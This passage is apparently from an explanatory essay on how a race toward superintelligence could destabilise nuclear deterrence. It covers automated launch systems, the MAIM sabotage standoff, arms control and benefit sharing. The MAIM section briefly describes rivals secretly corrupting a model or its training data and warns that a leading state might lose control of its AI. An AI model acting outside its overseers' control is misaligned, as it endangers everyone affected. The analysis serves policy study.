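The safest response is to keep up in AI. Mueller suggests that China might accept the United States reaching AGI first, learn what it could through espionage, and count on being better at using the technology. China would then have good reason to leave American AI companies alone, since it would depend on their progress. Delaney adds that if China could keep stealing American models until late in the race, the United States might never gain a large lead.

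A stolen model is less useful without the chips to run it. With a tenth of the leader's computing power, a follower could run only a tenth as many copies. It would also have to pursue the right technology. Delaney says that influential people in China seem more likely than influential Americans to doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China could be working on something else when language models get there. Russia is in a worse position because, in Delaney's view, it cannot compete in AI at all.

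A state can also gain time with decoys, more warheads and new ways to deliver them. China's arsenal is on course to grow from roughly 600 warheads to around 1,500 by 2035, according to *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026). If an attack on that arsenal and missile defences together stopped 99 per cent of the warheads, about six would get through today and about 15 in 2035. Russia is developing weapons that can get around missile defences, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile. It is also developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites.

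The target would have to keep paying for such measures as the leader's sensors improved. Powell identifies this burden as a separate cause of war, because a state may prefer to fight if deterring an attack indefinitely would cost more than trying to remove the threat.

A more dangerous step is to lower the nuclear threshold by threatening to use nuclear weapons over smaller provocations. NATO relied on a similar threat for much of the Cold War because it expected to lose a conventional war against larger Soviet armies. A target could warn that a blockade or an attack on its satellites would be grounds for nuclear use, which would make salami tactics riskier for the leading state. But the leading state might not believe the warning. Russia's published threshold, for example, did not stop Ukraine from attacking Russian bombers.

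The target could make its warnings more convincing by keeping missiles ready to fire immediately, or by letting local commanders decide when to use them. Letting commanders decide would require trusting each of them to recognise a false alarm.

### Automating retaliation

A government could go further and let a machine launch its nuclear weapons. Its opponents know that human leaders may be unwilling to fight a nuclear war that would destroy their own country, but a computer doesn't take the consequences into account unless it is programmed to. Strategists compare this to a game of chicken in which one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window, so that only the other can swerve.

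The survey experiments in *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), mentioned earlier, tested whether such a threat would work. In their fictional invasion of Estonia, Vladimir Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his troops there. In one version he kept control of the decision, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically. The table shows how automation changed respondents' answers.

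| Respondents | Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Support for crossing Putin's red line | Perceived chance of an accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Rose by 12.3 percentage points | Fell, with strong opposition up from 10.9 to 20 per cent | Rose by more than 13 points |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Rose | No statistically significant change | Rose |
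| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant change, at about 39 per cent in both versions | Fell by about 9 points | No significant change |

The second survey's result may have been weaker because it left out a sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The MPs read both versions in random order. Automation made them more willing to back down even though they did not think Russia was more likely to carry out its threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest the MPs may have been less certain of their estimates when a machine was in control, or may have thought voters would forgive them more easily for backing down.

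Automation might therefore strengthen a target's threats, but probably not enough to stop a determined leader. In the first survey, between 42 and 47 per cent of the people who read each version supported crossing the red line. In the story, British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that the automated system was on. A real government would have to convince its rival that the system was on, and a rival with much better AI might assume that it could hack or deceive it.

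An automated system could endanger everyone else by acting on a false alarm. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American attack. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that it was a computer error and did not pass the warning on. An automated system would need to make the same judgement on its own. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points out that nobody could train it on data from real nuclear wars, because there are none.

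### Sabotaging the leader's AI projects

The target could try to stop the leader from building a superintelligence in the first place. Hendrycks and colleagues think that if rivals can do this to one another, no state will try to gain dominance through AI, because it will expect the others to disable its project before completion. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) and believe it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

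A rival would start with espionage. It might then use hackers or a bribed insider to secretly corrupt a model or its training data. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, bomb the building, or threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues expect bombing would usually be unnecessary. They think a rival would have reason to act even if it trusted the leading state's intentions, because that state might lose control of its AI.

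Defending such a project would be difficult. Hendrycks and colleagues say that nobody can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. The leader might also face several rivals. If three states each independently had a 40 per cent chance of deciding to sabotage the project, there would be a 78 per cent chance that at least one would do so (1 − 0.6³).

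Delaney divides the argument into three premises, with the United States as the leader and China as its rival, and estimates how likely each is if the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | About 70% |
| China responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | About 60% |
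| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60% |

Multiplying the three gives about 25 per cent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25), which is Delaney's estimate of the chance that MAIM will slow AI down by at least six months. He leaves open whether the standoff would then last. The figures are personal judgements, and the result is sensitive to them. Raising each by ten percentage points would give 39 per cent, and lowering each by ten would give 15.

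Delaney gives the difficulty of neutralising a nuclear arsenal as a reason to doubt the first premise, that American superintelligence would leave China powerless. If China is confident that its missiles would survive a first strike, it has less need to attack American data centres. By making a disarming strike harder, decoys and submarines could therefore make a war over AI less likely.

Critics object that MAIM has no clear red lines, because an AI project becomes dangerous gradually, unlike a nuclear explosion, which is unmistakable. The leader could use salami tactics, adding chips and enlarging its training runs a little at a time, so that its rival never had an obvious moment to intervene. Even the point at which AI starts to improve itself is unclear.

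Delaney replies that vague limits can still deter. Russia does not know exactly what would make NATO shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably intrude more often if it knew that NATO never would. Delaney adds that a rival could show where its limits were by starting with small cyberattacks, which would leave time to negotiate before anyone fired a missile.

Both replies are more convincing if AI improves slowly. NATO can ignore nine intrusions and still respond to the tenth, but a state that hesitates during a sudden breakthrough might not get another chance. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves suggest that automated research could compress ten years of AI progress into one.

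Sabotage may also fail to delay the leader for long. Mueller considers the American AI industry too large and varied to attack easily, while Delaney thinks computing power is centralised enough to be vulnerable. Both could be right if a few attacks could delay the most advanced project without crippling the industry around it. Delaney also notes that the United States seemingly could not tell whether a long-range Chinese missile carried a nuclear warhead. A missile that China fired only to destroy a data centre might therefore start a nuclear war.

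The leader could not easily deter sabotage by threatening the same in return. Mueller observes that a state losing the race might gladly accept damage to its own AI program in exchange for damaging the leader's more valuable one. The leader would need to threaten something worse, and it could do so only if it knew who was responsible.

### Threatening nuclear war over a data centre

If sabotage failed, the target could threaten to use nuclear weapons unless the leading state stopped. Delaney's list of possible Chinese actions ends with small nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure and nuclear explosions high above the United States that would disable electronics. He considers both much less likely than cyberattacks. A threat of a high-altitude explosion, like a nuclear threat against satellites, would be more believable than a threat to destroy a city. But if China carried it out, American leaders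 would still have to decide, perhaps within minutes, whether more warheads were on the way.

The leader's response would depend partly on what it expected to happen if it stopped. In the earlier example, the target accepted up to a 10 per cent risk of nuclear war. If the leader would give up a gain of 50 by stopping, it accepts only a 5 per cent risk and backs down first. But if the leader expects the target to overtake it and build superintelligence instead, it might lose 150 by stopping. It would then accept a 15 per cent risk, and the target would have to back down.

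The target's threat is therefore more likely to work if the target also offers to stop its own AI development. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to attack American AI, it would probably also accept limits on its own. The United States would need a way to verify those limits, because a secret Chinese project could otherwise win the race while American laboratories were paused.

As with salami tactics, the target would have trouble deciding when to threaten nuclear war. Few people would believe an early threat over a computer program, and by the time there was proof of danger, the leading state might already know where the target's missiles were.

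### Acting on a false belief

A government that believes AI will make a disarming strike against it reliable could start a war to prevent one, even if James Fearon is right that AI will never do this. Mueller argues that peace depends less on how fast AI is really improving than on what leaders believe and expect.

In the earlier example, the target saw a 50 per cent chance of losing everything it valued and accepted a 10 per cent risk of nuclear war. If the true chance were 1 per cent, a well-informed government would accept a risk of only 0.2 per cent (0.01 × 200 ÷ 1,000). The mistake makes the target accept 50 times as much risk. Governments have made similar mistakes. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq partly because they wrongly believed it had weapons of mass destruction.

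The leading state's own companies may encourage such fears, because they attract investors by promising revolutionary technology. Mueller advises a leading state with a nervous rival not to exaggerate the military value of AGI, but admits that the American government has little influence on this debate compared with the industry.

In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the long period of uncertainty before AGI is the most dangerous, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Openness would help correct false beliefs. But if power really was shifting, greater speed would worsen the commitment problem, because the target would have less time to adapt and the leader would have less time to offer it concessions.

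Mueller is fairly optimistic, because leaders tend to avoid large risks that they recognise, and the harm from a war between great powers is obvious. He worries more about small or deniable attacks, which seem to carry little risk but could lead to a larger war.

A state that expected to survive its rival's breakthrough would also feel less pressure to act before it happened. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, rather than rely on winning the race. The same approach would suit a state that was already behind, though that state would have fewer resources to carry it out.

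### What could the two sides agree on?

An agreement can solve the commitment problem only if it remains worth keeping after the leader has grown stronger. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 shows how difficult this is. The United States and the Soviet Union strictly limited their missile defences so that both would remain able to retaliate. Each could check the other by satellite, because large radars and interceptor sites are hard to hide. But either side could leave with six months' notice, and the United States left in 2002. Hendrycks and colleagues want a similar understanding that neither side will fortify its AI data centres, so that both remain open to sabotage.

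Limits on submarine tracking would be harder to check, because navies also use sonar to find attack submarines and scientists collect some of the same data for climate research. Rivals could instead agree to keep their search vessels out of each other's patrol areas, as some strategists proposed during the Cold War. A target might notice drones entering its defended patrol areas, but inspectors could not rule out that a rival had found a better way to analyse old sonar recordings.

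Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses look alike, and inspections thorough enough to tell them apart would expose secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel and require recognisable hardware or technical markers in military AI. This might help with drones and other weapons that inspectors can see, but much less with AI that analyses intelligence inside a government building.

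Hendrycks and colleagues suggest having an AI inspect a laboratory's code on site and report only whether it complies with the agreement. The weaker state would need to know that it could trust the AI, and it might lack the expertise to check.

Sharing the benefits of AI could make waiting more attractive to the target. In the territorial example, the first year's income was not enough to prevent war because the declining state expected so little afterwards. Mueller argues that rewards work best when they continue and depend on good behaviour. A leader could supply AI services or new medicines every year as long as the target behaved well. The target would still worry that the leader would end the supply once it no longer feared the target, and the leader would worry about helping a rival to arm.

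Shared dangers might also lead the two sides to cooperate. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) extends a game model of the race to include risks such as misuse and AI that pursues the wrong goals, and suggests that these risks could create conditions for cooperation. Tan, as noted earlier, doubts that shared danger would restrain either side.

The hardest promise to make believable is that the leader will not coerce the target once it has overwhelming power. Delaney finds it difficult to imagine anything the United States could say beforehand that would bind it afterwards, because other countries could no longer put pressure on it. He raises the possibility of building a rule into the AI that would make it refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and block any attempt to build a new AI without the same rule. American leaders might be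 unwilling to restrict themselves so tightly, and China would have to trust that no unrestricted copy existed.

A more familiar way to make a promise believable is to leave the other side able to punish a breach. The target's nuclear arsenal already gives the leader a reason to keep its word, so an agreement that protected the target's missiles and submarines would make the leader's other promises more believable. The leader would have to accept that agreement while it still feared the target's arsenal.

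Governments had agreed on very little of this by late 2026. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had expired in February, and China had never joined it. Schwartz and Horowitz blame Russia for most of that failure. Russia has made no pledge like the 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on human control of nuclear weapons. Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on superintelligence, and American officials also announced a channel for discussing AI incidents. These talks might help to correct a false alarm, but they do not in themselves limit missile defences, submarine tracking or the race to build superintelligence.
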